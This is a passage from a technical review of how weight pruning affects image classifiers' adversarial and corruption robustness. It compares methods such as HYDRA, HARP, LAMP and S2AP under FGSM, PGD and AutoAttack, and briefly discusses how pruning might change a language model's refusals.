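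Accuracy under attack similarly rose and then fell as activations became sparser. A penalty that increased the share of inactive neurons feeding LeNet-300-100's last layer from 45% to 76% raised accuracy under FGSM from 28.6% to 39.9%. A stronger penalty, which left 95% of those neurons inactive, reduced that accuracy to 21.0%. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of its original 98.2% in both cases.

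These experiments are careful about random variation but weak on attacks, since both ℓ∞ attacks take only a single gradient step.

### Eight methods on one network

Ayle and colleagues extended the question to other pruning methods. They tested eight: SNIP, GraSP and CroPit applied before training, CroPit applied early in training, SNIP applied after training, magnitude pruning with rewinding, and two versions of Edge-popup, which learns a mask while the weights stay fixed. They trained each ResNet18 with three random seeds and plotted its accuracy relative to the dense network's.

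Almost all the methods raised accuracy under ℓ∞ FGSM at 8/255. The dense network's accuracy under this attack was only 19.9%, so a large relative gain can still leave accuracy low. A pruned network with one and a half times that accuracy would misclassify about 70% of the attacked images.

Pruning did not improve accuracy under ℓ2 FGSM. Ayle and colleagues connect this with the ℓ∞ advantage that Guo and colleagues had described, and with a 2020 study by Verdenius and colleagues that found lower robustness under C&W. But Ayle and colleagues report the same budget of 8/255 for both norms, which allows far less change under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞, so their ℓ2 test was very weak. The attack may have left most images correctly classified, in which case pruning had little to improve.

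### Stronger and more varied attacks

Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, attacked each pruned network directly, using PGD with 40 steps for ℓ∞, C&W for ℓ2, and a third attack for ℓ0, the number of pixels changed. They combined four architectures with nine pruning methods, which removed single weights, kernels or whole filters, either by magnitude or at random. They chose attack budgets small enough that some attacks failed on an undefended network.

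The table shows results for their ResNet18, trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with individual weights pruned by global magnitude. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Sparsity | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | C&W, ε = 15 | ℓ0, 70 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.6% | 68.5% | 55.2% | 34.8% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 69.5% | 56.9% | 37.7% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
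| 75% | 86.6% | 69.5% | 56.3% | 34.7% | 48.2% | 46.2% |
| 87.5% | 86.8% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 47.3% | 38.7% |
| 93.75% | 86.0% | 62.7% | 42.8% | 15.8% | 39.1% | 25.1% |

Merkle and colleagues call 50% and 75% sparsity "sweet spots", but the accuracy gains at those levels are at most about three percentage points. They evaluated this network on only 256 images, so a single accuracy near 35% has a standard error of about three points. Comparing the networks on the same images cancels part of that error, but the safer reading is that moderate pruning made no clear difference.

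The losses in robustness at high sparsity are much too large to be noise. At 93.75% sparsity, the network was slightly more accurate than the dense one on clean images but had lost more than half of its accuracy under PGD at 1/255. This result confirms, with a better attack, Guo and colleagues' warning about over-pruning. The loss is easy to miss at a smaller budget because it was only about six points at 0.25/255.

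Under C&W, by contrast, some form of filter pruning left the network more robust than the unpruned one even at high sparsity. Merkle and colleagues call this result intriguing but do not explain it. They ran no other ℓ2 attack that could show whether C&W had simply worked less well on these networks. However, removing filters at random until a sixteenth of the weights remained lowered clean accuracy from 86.3% to 80.4%.

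*On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (Jordao and Pedrini, 2021) reports more positive results. On ResNet56, pruning filters improved robustness by 1.58 to 3.68 points depending on the attack, and pruning whole layers improved it by 1.05 to 3.20. Pruning also helped MobileNetV2 and VGG16, but in one test with changes that preserve an image's meaning, pruning both filters and layers lowered robustness by 4.13 points. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the tests consisted of FGSM, transfer attacks, occlusions and these meaning-preserving changes. An occlusion covers part of the image without searching for the worst change within a budget, so resisting occlusions is different from resisting PGD. Fine-tuning on augmented images may also explain gains of this size.

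In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) removed 10% to 50% of the filters from four architectures. They tested the pruned networks against seven attacks, including PGD, but generated the adversarial inputs using the original dense networks. They concluded that pruning has a negligible effect on robustness. For example, ResNet50's accuracy on the PGD inputs was 7.8% before pruning and between 7.1% and 8.3% after pruning by one of the criteria.

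Withstanding a transfer attack like this is weak evidence of robustness, but the attack can reveal weaknesses that the two networks share. The attacks carried over almost completely, so a company that deploys a pruned version of a public network should assume that adversarial inputs made for the public network will also work against the pruned one.

Pruning helped in a few cases. Removing 10% of MobileNet's filters by one criterion raised its accuracy on PGD inputs from 7.4% to 18.3%, but removing 20% lowered it to 4.6%. Since the gain disappeared at 20%, it probably came from that particular pruning run. Clean accuracy also rose by up to five points after pruning, which Vora and colleagues attribute partly to the fine-tuning. Their dense networks had a clean accuracy of 78% to 83%, so more training could have improved them even without pruning.

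### How far the attack explains the disagreement

| Study | Attacks | Effect of pruning on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | FGSM and a variant, DeepFool, C&W | Higher at moderate sparsity, lower at extreme sparsity |
| Jordao and Pedrini | FGSM, transfer attacks, occlusions, meaning-preserving changes | Usually higher by one to four points |
| Ayle and colleagues | FGSM | Higher under ℓ∞, not under ℓ2 |
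| Merkle and colleagues | PGD, C&W, an ℓ0 attack | About equal up to 75% sparsity for single weights, then lower |
| Vora and colleagues | Seven attacks built on the dense network | About equal |

The studies that used FGSM found the clearest ℓ∞ gains, but little of the gain remained when Merkle and colleagues used PGD attacks generated for the pruned networks. Attack strength therefore probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. No study in the table tested this directly by attacking the same pruned networks with both FGSM and PGD generated for them.

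The choice of attack cannot explain all the conflicting results. In the 2018 study by Wang and colleagues that Pavlitska and colleagues review, pruning made ordinarily trained networks less robust under FGSM, the same attack under which others found gains. Pavlitska and colleagues consider this evidence weaker and say that is why the study remained unpublished. They also point out that both studies they found with positive results retrained their networks after pruning, and that networks without retraining were generally less robust.

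The ℓ2 results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Guo and colleagues averaged the distance to the nearest error that the attack found, while Ayle and colleagues measured accuracy at one perturbation budget. Suppose the distances for three images are 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0 before pruning and 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0 afterwards. The average rises from 0.8 to 1.1, but accuracy at a budget of 0.15 falls from 100% to 67%. Both measurements would be correct, but the first would suggest that pruning improved robustness and the second that pruning reduced it.

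The useful experiment when pruning an ordinarily trained network is to run PGD after each pruning round, at a perturbation budget where the dense network still classifies about half the images correctly. That budget will usually be far below 8/255.

### Two results from 2026

The largest reported gain under PGD is in *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026). The goal was to prune ResNet-50 classifiers trained on images from several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, so that they would work on a domain absent from training. The method freezes the weights and trains a score for each one that determines whether it is kept.

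At regular intervals, it also computes each weight's gradient separately for every training domain. The weight becomes more likely to be kept if the gradients all have the same sign, and less likely if they conflict. For example, if the signs in three domains are plus, plus and minus, one pair agrees and two disagree, so the weight becomes more likely to be removed.

At 80% sparsity, the pruned networks did far better than the dense ones in the middle of the range of budgets. These are the results on the training domains of two datasets:

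| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.5/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, dense | 96.0% | 81.0% | 35.5% | 5.7% |
| PACS, 80% sparse | 96.2% | 91.4% | 69.3% | 12.4% |
| OfficeHome, dense | 82.0% | 56.2% | 19.1% | 2.5% |
| OfficeHome, 80% sparse | 78.3% | 66.3% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

A gain of 34 points is unlikely to be noise, and it contradicts the claim that PGD always removes the benefit. But the attack took only five steps at the two smallest budgets and ten at the others, and Sazdar and colleagues did not use AutoAttack. Training the mask also lowers the loss on the training data, much as training the weights does, and the dense network had no equivalent extra training. If this made the sparse network much more confident, PGD with cross-entropy loss could overstate its robustness. A test with the DLR loss would reveal this.

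Even if the gain is real, sparsity may not be the cause. Sazdar and colleagues attacked only the dense network and their own pruned one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of removing 80% of the weights from the effect of choosing them by agreement between domains. The advantage on the unseen PACS domains also disappeared at 8/255, where the dense network scored 4.4% and the sparse one 4.1%.

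*Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (Sulyok, Palla and colleagues, 2026) studies much sparser networks, but its results concern a different kind of robustness. The classifiers for digits, letters and clothing have three layers that are 99% sparse from the start, followed by a small dense output layer. After each pass through the data, training removes some weak connections and adds the same number elsewhere.

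In all five tests, Sulyok and colleagues damaged the trained network's weights and left the images unchanged, although the abstract mentions an "adversarial attack". Accuracy hardly fell when they removed up to 80% of the remaining connections, starting with the smallest, which would leave about 0.2% of all possible connections in the sparse layers. When they started with the largest, accuracy collapsed after they had removed only a few per cent. These results are useful to anyone who wants to compress such a network further or worries about faulty hardware, but they provide no evidence about adversarial inputs.

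### Corrupted images and unfamiliar domains

Noise, blur and fog also make classifiers fail, even when no one has optimized them to cause errors. Ayle and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, and found that most pruning methods maintained the dense network's accuracy. At high sparsity, methods that prune during training did slightly better than those that prune before it.

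The effect of pruning varied with the type of corruption, which the average does not show. At the highest severity, the dense network classified 22.7% of images with Gaussian noise correctly, while the eight pruning methods achieved 24.1% to 44.5%. In fog, six of the eight did worse than the dense network's 70.0%. Most also did poorly on low-contrast images. The comparison favours pruning because Ayle and colleagues report each method's best result across several sparsity levels, but only a single result for the dense network.

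Other papers also disagree. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) argued that suitable compression can improve accuracy on shifted data. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) argued that pruned networks lose more accuracy on such data than their ordinary test accuracy indicates.

Sazdar and colleagues' results on unseen domains fit both views, depending on the sparsity. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy was 65.7% for the dense network, 65.9% at 40% sparsity and 62.2% at 80%. At 80% sparsity, the network therefore kept about 95% of the dense accuracy, less than the "over 98%" in their introduction. The change in accuracy also varied greatly between datasets. At 80% sparsity, accuracy on PACS was slightly above the dense network's, but on photographs from wildlife cameras it was 46.4%, compared with 54.2% for the dense network. Someone who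 expects a particular kind of shift, such as fog on a road camera, therefore needs to test the pruned network on that shift.

### Language models

All these experiments used image classifiers, and their results do not establish whether a pruned language model resists harmful prompts. An image attacker can make only small changes to the input and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Someone trying to misuse a language model can write any text and succeeds if the model gives help that its developers trained it to refuse. Pruning could weaken refusals if they depend on weights that contribute little to the model's output on the ordinary text used to score weights for removal. It could also appear to strengthen refusals if the pruned model no longer follows complicated instructions. A fair comparison with the dense model would therefore measure refusals of harmful requests, refusals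 of harmless ones, and performance on ordinary tasks.

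## Pruning a network trained against attacks

Pruning an ordinary network rarely makes it robust, so anyone who needs a small robust network has to train a network against attacks and then try to keep it robust while removing weights. On CIFAR-10, the best methods remove 90% of the weights and lose a few points of robust accuracy. At 99% sparsity, robust accuracy varies widely between methods, and much of the difference comes from how they divide the remaining weights among layers.

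### Training, choosing a mask and fine-tuning

Of the 26 adversarial pruning methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed, 15 follow the same three steps:

1. Train the dense network adversarially, or take one that somebody else has trained this way.
2. Choose a mask at the target sparsity and set all other weights to zero.
3. Fine-tune the remaining weights with more adversarial training, keeping the mask fixed.

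Six of the other methods choose the mask before the main training run, and five prune during it. Some methods repeat steps 2 and 3, removing a few more weights each time, but several comparisons found almost no benefit over pruning once.

Step 2 differs most between methods. The ideal mask would leave the lowest loss under attack:

$$m^* \in \arg\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(m \odot w,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

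Pruning a network trained against attacks is the ordinary pruning problem with an attacker added, and trying every mask is just as impossible. Removing the lowest-magnitude weights avoids that search but doesn't account for the attacker. Suppose an output is $1.0a - 0.2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two neurons and $b$ is close to zero on clean images. An attack raises $a$ by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.5, so the two effects cancel. Magnitude pruning removes the weight of −0.2 first. Clean accuracy hardly changes, but the attack now moves the output by 0.1.

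### HYDRA: a trainable score for every weight

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let the robust loss choose the mask. They attach an importance score to each weight and train the scores while the weights stay frozen. The scores start in proportion to the weights:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}}}\cdot\frac{w_i}{\max_j |w_j|}$$

The maximum covers all weights in the same layer, and fan-in is the number of inputs to each of the layer's neurons. For every batch of training images, HYDRA then does the following:

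1. Keep the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values in each layer, and set the rest to zero.
2. Attack this subnetwork with PGD and compute its loss on the attacked images.
3. Adjust all the scores to lower that loss, including the scores of weights that are currently zero.

When the scores have finished training, they determine the final mask. Fine-tuning then starts from the weights of the dense network.

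Adjusting the scores requires a trick. A weight is either in or out, so a tiny change to its score usually has no effect on the loss, and the true gradient is zero. HYDRA uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the mask entry as if it rose and fell smoothly with the score. If $\hat w_i = m_i w_i$ is the weight after masking and $s_i$ now stands for the absolute score, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat w_i}$$

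The right-hand side estimates how much the robust loss would change if a removed weight were restored. When the estimate is negative, restoring the weight should help, so its score rises. Suppose a kept weight has a score of 0.40 and an estimate of +0.04, and a removed one has a score of 0.05 and an estimate of −0.10. With a step size of 1 and constant gradients, the scores after three steps are 0.28 and 0.35, so the removed weight replaces the kept one. SNIP uses the same product of weight and gradient, but it drops the sign, uses the clean loss and computes the score only once.

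The table shows the clean accuracy of a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and its robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. The dense parent had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy.

| Sparse network | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
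| HYDRA with random starting scores | 74.8% / 45.2% | 72.5% / 42.3% | 65.4% / 36.8% |
| HYDRA | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning grows from 1.8 points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity to 7.6 at 99%. But HYDRA does worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity when its scores start at random values instead of being based on weight magnitudes. Three other random initializations give similar results. Magnitude is therefore a good starting point for choosing which weights to keep but a poor final criterion, and HYDRA is best understood as correcting a magnitude mask.

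The loss in step 2 can be any training loss, so Sehwag and colleagues also used HYDRA with training methods that certify robustness.

### HARP: learned layer rates

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. Zhao and Wressnegger (2023), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, keep its trainable scores but also train the share of weights that each layer keeps. In their method, HARP, layer $l$ keeps a share

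$$a_l = a_{\min} + (1 - a_{\min})\,\sigma(r_l), \qquad a_{\min} = 0.1\,a_{\text{target}}$$

where $r_l$ is a trainable number and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the network as a whole must keep 1% of its weights, every layer keeps at least 0.1%, so no layer disappears completely. HARP minimises the robust loss plus a penalty for keeping too many weights:

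$$L_{\text{robust}} + \gamma\,\max\left(\frac{\text{weights kept now}}{\text{weights allowed}} - 1,\; 0\right)$$

If the network keeps 3% and the target is 1%, the penalty is $2\gamma$. HARP starts with a small $\gamma$ and raises it step by step until the network reaches the target. Choosing the mask takes 20 passes through the data, and fine-tuning then takes another 100.

The penalty depends on the number of weights, so pruning large layers reduces it with the least harm to the network. VGG-16's first layer has only 1,728 weights, and removing them all would make the network useless while bringing it barely closer to the target. HARP therefore keeps a larger share of the weights in the first and last layers and prunes the middle layers more. At 99.9% sparsity, a competing method, BCS-P, left only two of those 1,728 weights, and the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the same as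 random guessing.

To find out whether the scores or the layer rates matter more, Zhao and Wressnegger trained each without the other. These are robust accuracies for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD:

| What HARP trains | 99% sparsity | 99.9% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 43.69% | 35.92% |
| Layer rates only | 46.64% | 27.54% |
| Both | 50.36% | 39.39% |

At 99% sparsity, how many weights each layer kept mattered more than which ones. At 99.9%, which weights were kept mattered more, perhaps because a layer may have so few left that each choice has a large effect.

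### ADMM and TwinRep

Two other approaches make the unimportant weights small during training, so that removing the smallest ones does less damage. The first is ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which Ye and colleagues used for their pruned networks. It keeps a second, sparse copy $z$ of the weights and repeats three updates:

- Train $w$ to minimise the robust loss plus $\frac{\rho}{2}\|w - z + u\|_2^2$, which pulls the weights towards the copy.
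- Set $z$ to the $k$ largest entries of $w + u$, with zeros elsewhere.
- Add $w - z$ to $u$, which keeps a running total of the disagreement.

If the weights are (0.9, 0.3) and only one can be kept, the copy is (0.9, 0), and the penalty pulls the 0.3 towards zero. The weight soon shrinks unless reducing it would greatly raise the robust loss. After enough rounds, ADMM removes the smallest weights and fine-tunes the rest.

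TwinRep writes each weight as a product of two numbers, $w = ab$, and trains both adversarially. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the product by about $-\eta\,(a^2 + b^2)\,g$, where $g$ is the gradient for $w$. If $a = b = 1$, the factor $a^2 + b^2$ is 2. If $a = b = 0.1$, the weight is 0.01 and the factor is 0.02, so the weight moves a hundred times more slowly. Weights near zero therefore tend to stay there. Ordinary weight decay, a penalty on $a^2 + b^2$, strengthens the effect. The smallest possible value of $(a^2+b^2)/2$ for a given product is $|w|$, so the decay acts as a penalty on the weight's absolute size, which pushes weights towards exactly zero. After training, the two numbers are multiplied into a single weight, so the final network has no extra weights.

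### Results under AutoAttack

Piras and colleagues pruned a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with each method whose code they could run, then attacked the pruned networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table omits only RST, which never trains the weights. PwoA uses ADMM and then fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate its parent. MAD uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how much robustness depends on each weight. Li20 is a lottery ticket method based on weight magnitude. A dash in the parent column means the method does not start from a robust dense network.

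| Method | Dense parent | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% | Clean accuracy at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% | 83.11% |
| Flying Bird | — | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% | 75.40% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% | 72.21% |
| ADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% | 71.17% |
| Robust Bird | — | 43.35% | 44.60% | 37.08% | 69.36% |
| TwinRep | — | 42.93% | 41.47% | 36.10% | 64.97% |
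| Li20 | — | 41.31% | 39.29% | 31.37% | 59.42% |
| MAD | 43.50% | 41.10% | 38.96% | 29.26% | 58.90% |
| PwoA | 49.48% | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% | 76.33% |

At 90% sparsity, the nine methods are within six points of each other. ADMM lost the least relative to its parent, 0.7 points. HARP lost 4.1 points but was still more robust than ADMM, because its parent was five points better than ADMM's. Final robust accuracy is more useful for choosing a network to deploy, but a small loss from the parent is better evidence that the pruning worked well.

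At 99% sparsity, HARP and Flying Bird were the only methods above 40%. Piras and colleagues suggest this is because both adjust the sparsity of each layer during training. On VGG-16, however, HYDRA beat HARP at 90% and 95% sparsity. TwinRep is in the lower half of this table but leads the benchmark's tests of structured pruning.

HARP's robust accuracy is practically the same at all three sparsities, four points below its parent. If lost weights caused the drop, it should grow as more weights go. The training loss offers a better explanation. Zhao and Wressnegger tested three versions of adversarial training. One is the standard version with PGD. TRADES trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked version, and MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies. Their AutoAttack results for ResNet18 at 99%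 sparsity were:

| Training loss | Dense parent | HARP | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.30% | 45.58% | 40.89% |
| TRADES | 49.48% | 45.53% | 41.99% |
| MART | 46.39% | 44.89% | 42.08% |

HARP therefore lost nothing with PGD, 1.5 points with MART and about four with TRADES. The benchmark's parent network matches the TRADES network in both clean and robust accuracy, but the pruned networks more closely resemble the dense PGD network, whose clean accuracy was 82.89%. If the benchmark fine-tuned a TRADES parent with the PGD loss, much of HARP's apparent drop came from changing the loss.

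### Magnitude pruning with better layer rates

Few of the papers that propose complicated criteria compare them with magnitude pruning, so Piras and colleagues ran that comparison themselves. They also tested magnitude pruning with LAMP (layer-adaptive magnitude pruning), which sets a separate sparsity for each layer by formula. LAMP scores each weight against the others in its layer that are at least as large:

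$$\text{score}_i = \frac{w_i^2}{\sum_{j:\,|w_j| \ge |w_i|} w_j^2}$$

LAMP then removes the weights with the lowest scores across the whole network. Suppose one layer has weights of 0.9 and 0.3 and another has 0.09 and 0.03. Removing the two smallest weights by magnitude would delete the second layer. LAMP gives the two weights in each layer scores of 1 and 0.1, so each layer keeps its larger weight. The largest weight in any layer scores 1, which prevents layer collapse.

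| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP rates | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |

At 99% sparsity, LAMP raised robust accuracy by seven points without any extra training. It did better than TwinRep, Li20, MAD and PwoA, and practically matched ADMM. At 90% sparsity, it beat only MAD and Li20.

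LAMP rates also help methods that train scores. When Zhao and Wressnegger used them in HYDRA, robust accuracy under PGD at 99% sparsity rose from 45.84% to 50.07%, almost equal to HARP's 50.36%. On this task, computing the rates with a formula gave nearly all the benefit of learning them. HARP had a clear lead only at 99.9% sparsity, with 39.39% compared with 35.91% for HYDRA with LAMP rates.

The formula failed on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. These are Zhao and Wressnegger's clean and AutoAttack accuracies for a ResNet50 at a budget of 4/255, whose dense parent had 60.25% and 28.79%:

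| Method | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 35.26% / 11.01% | 11.41% / 3.69% |
| HYDRA | 49.08% / 19.76% | 27.88% / 10.01% |
| HYDRA with LAMP rates | 44.43% / 16.95% | 22.57% / 7.78% |
| HARP | 55.21% / 22.57% | 34.62% / 11.24% |

LAMP made HYDRA worse at both sparsities. Zhao and Wressnegger point out that HARP keeps more weights in the early layers and in the last one, which distinguishes all 1,000 classes. HARP also beat HYDRA in Piras and colleagues' ImageNet results, with 23.35%, 22.88% and 12.56% at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity, against HYDRA's 21.36%, 19.71% and 10.37%. No method comes close to preserving robustness at 99% sparsity on ImageNet, so the CIFAR-10 results are a poor guide to how far a larger classifier can be pruned.

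### S2AP: making the mask less sensitive

A mask based on scores can change abruptly. If two weights on either side of the cutoff have scores of 0.500 and 0.499, a shift of 0.002 swaps them, and many such swaps at once can change the robust loss considerably. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, look for scores whose mask still works after a small shift:

$$\min_s\;\max_{\|z_l\| \le \gamma\|s_l\|}\; L_{\text{robust}}\big(w \odot M(s + z, k)\big)$$

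Here $M(s, k)$ is the mask that keeps the $k$ highest scores, and $z$ is the shift of the scores that raises the loss most. In each layer, the length of the shift is at most a small fraction $\gamma$ of the length of the score vector (0.1% to 0.75% in the experiments). Each training step attacks the images, shifts the scores once in the direction that raises the loss, and updates the original scores with the gradient computed at the shifted ones. The procedure works with any method that trains scores, and it made the mask search 6% to 23% longer.

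The table shows AutoAttack results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.86% | 50.10% | 47.55% | 48.30% |
| 90% | 49.47% | 50.34% | 46.76% | 47.27% |
| 95% | 48.29% | 49.50% | 42.95% | 44.21% |
| 99% | 42.24% | 42.98% | 36.10% | 37.24% |

These networks were trained with TRADES throughout, so their accuracies are not comparable with the benchmark's. HARP without S2AP is four points higher here than in the benchmark at 90% sparsity and three points lower at 99%. At 90% it matched its dense parent's 49.36%. The result at 90% supports the suspicion that the loss function caused HARP's drop at that sparsity in the benchmark, but the result at 99% means that HARP does not reliably keep its robustness at that sparsity.

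The gains are around one point, and the mask accounts for only part of them. S2AP also changes the fine-tuning by shifting the remaining weights in the worst direction at each step. Before fine-tuning, HARP's ResNet18 mask at 90% sparsity had a robust accuracy of 49.42% without S2AP and 49.60% with it. At 95%, the S2AP mask was slightly worse. The clearest improvement was on VGG-16 at 99%, where HARP's accuracy before fine-tuning rose from 24.22% to 36.41%. After fine-tuning, the 12-point lead shrank to 0.7 points. Testing the original masks with S2AP's fine-tuning would separate the two effects.

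Piras, Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to a more stable mask, and they measure stability by how far the mask moves from the first one. This is a doubtful measure of quality because a mask that never changed would score perfectly, and the first mask is close to plain magnitude pruning.

The results on house numbers were erratic. With HYDRA on a WideResNet, S2AP raised robust accuracy from 31.24% to 42.43% at 99% sparsity but lowered it from 43.99% to 38.89% at 95%. Swings this large between neighbouring sparsities suggest that the training runs were unstable.

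Piras, Zhao and colleagues also tested S2AP on a small eight-layer vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, and believe these are the first adversarial pruning results for a vision transformer. They used HYDRA because HARP's layer rates do not carry over directly to transformers. S2AP raised robust accuracy from 26.45% to 27.85% at 20% sparsity and from 24.71% to 25.86% at 50%. Clean accuracy was only about 64%, and these sparsities are mild compared with those for convolutional networks. The experiment shows that S2AP can be applied to a transformer, but does not show whether transformers can stay robust after losing 90% of their weights.

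### When the pruned network beats its parent

At face value, pruning made an adversarially trained network more robust in the benchmark's tests on house numbers. HARP's dense ResNet18 had a robust accuracy of 42.08%, and the pruned versions had 45.39% at 90% sparsity and 45.95% at 95%. The gain of nearly four points at 95% sparsity is too large to be sampling error, since the test set has about 26,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of HYDRA's VGG-16 rose from 42.78% to 43.81% at 90% sparsity.

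Fine-tuning is the obvious alternative explanation, because it gives the pruned network 100 more passes of adversarial training than its parent. The S2AP experiments allow a partial check because they started from a parent with the same accuracy and measured robustness before and after fine-tuning. With HARP's original method at 90% sparsity, the mask alone raised robust accuracy from 42.08% to 49.04%, and fine-tuning then lowered it to 40.14%. Fine-tuning also lowered robustness at the other three sparsities. These drops look like the robust overfitting that large networks show late in adversarial training.

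In this case, the gain came before fine-tuning. That still does not make sparsity the cause, because training the scores is also a form of adversarial training. It takes 20 passes and lowers the robust loss by switching weights off instead of adjusting them. The parent may also have overfitted, in which case almost any change that undid some of the overfitting would help. A fair comparison would use a dense parent whose training stopped at its best point on validation images, or one trained for another 20 passes. Without that comparison, these results don't establish that pruning increases robustness, only that it need not reduce it.

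The results here also depend on the attack used for testing. Zhao and Wressnegger used HARP with TRADES to prune the same kind of house number network to 99% sparsity. Robust accuracy rose slightly under PGD, from 57.12% to 57.80%. Under AutoAttack it fell from 42.08% to 36.42%, below both HYDRA (40.68%) and BCS-P (43.20%). Of the four methods tested, HARP ranked first under PGD and third under AutoAttack.

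### Hardware faults

A sparse network on a cheap or specialised chip may lose more weights after deployment, when memory cells fail. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) simulated one such failure, in which a weight becomes stuck at zero. They adversarially trained a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits, pruned it by magnitude, retrained it, and then set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero. The table shows accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3, with the standard deviation over five runs.

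| Sparsity | No faults | 40% of remaining weights faulty | 80% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2% ± 0.9 | 60.5% ± 29.5 | 11.3% ± 0.2 |
| 40% | 91.3% ± 1.3 | 81.1% ± 4.7 | 12.5% ± 2.0 |
| 80% | 89.6% ± 1.3 | 54.8% ± 17.8 | 11.8% ± 1.5 |

Pruning did not clearly make the network more sensitive to faults. The better result at 40% sparsity does not reliably show that pruning helps, because a standard deviation of 30 points over five runs leaves the average uncertain by about 13 points. Dangarikar and Merkel treat the trends as directional only.

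Adversarial training seemed to make the network less tolerant of faults. Its clean accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than that of an ordinarily trained network, and the two diverged visibly beyond 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that faults push the boundary between classes back towards the images, but they did not test this.

Comparing the columns also shows how much it matters which weights are removed and whether the rest are retrained. A network with 80% of its weights pruned was 89.6% accurate under attack, while a dense network that lost 80% of its weights to faults was 11.3% accurate. Both had the same number of weights left, but the pruned network lost only its smallest weights, and the rest were retrained.

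### Choosing a method and spotting failure

A practitioner should first choose one training loss and use it for the parent, the mask and the fine-tuning, since changing the loss can shift robust accuracy as much as a poor mask does. Magnitude pruning with LAMP rates is a good first attempt because it needs no mask training. If it loses too much accuracy, the next step is HYDRA with the same rates. HARP is worth its extra complexity on large tasks, where LAMP's rates failed, and at very high sparsity. Someone without a robust parent could instead use Flying Bird, which needs only one training run and was the most robust method in the benchmark at 90% and 95% sparsity on ResNet18. S2AP can be added last to gain a point or so.

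Saving the network before fine-tuning is easy and protects against the kind of loss seen on house numbers. In the S2AP experiments, fine-tuning HARP's ResNet18 at 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10 changed robust accuracy by only 0.05 points, whereas fine-tuning VGG-16 at 99% raised it by 17 points. Whether 100 passes are worthwhile therefore depends on the network, and measuring robust accuracy on validation images will show early on whether they are.

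Clean accuracy is a poor indicator of lost robustness. At 99% sparsity, PwoA had higher clean accuracy than HYDRA but had lost 20 points of robust accuracy. When the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack widens, as it did in HARP's house number network, the PGD results no longer track the network's real robustness. Counting the remaining weights in each layer takes seconds and would have revealed the BCS-P failure before any attack was run.

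It also helps to check which images the parent classifies robustly but the pruned network does not. Suppose four images lie 8.5, 9, 12 and 20 from the parent's boundary, in units of 1/255, as measured by a minimum-norm attack, and pruning shortens every distance by 10%. Only the first image drops below the budget of 8. When pruning weakens the network generally like this, the images nearest the parent's boundary should fail first, and a slightly lower sparsity may make them robust again. If the pruned network also fails on images that were far from the parent's boundary, or if the failures are concentrated in one or two classes, the mask has probably removed something that those images depend on, and a different mask is more likely to help than more fine-tuning.

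## Searching for a robust subnetwork inside fixed weights

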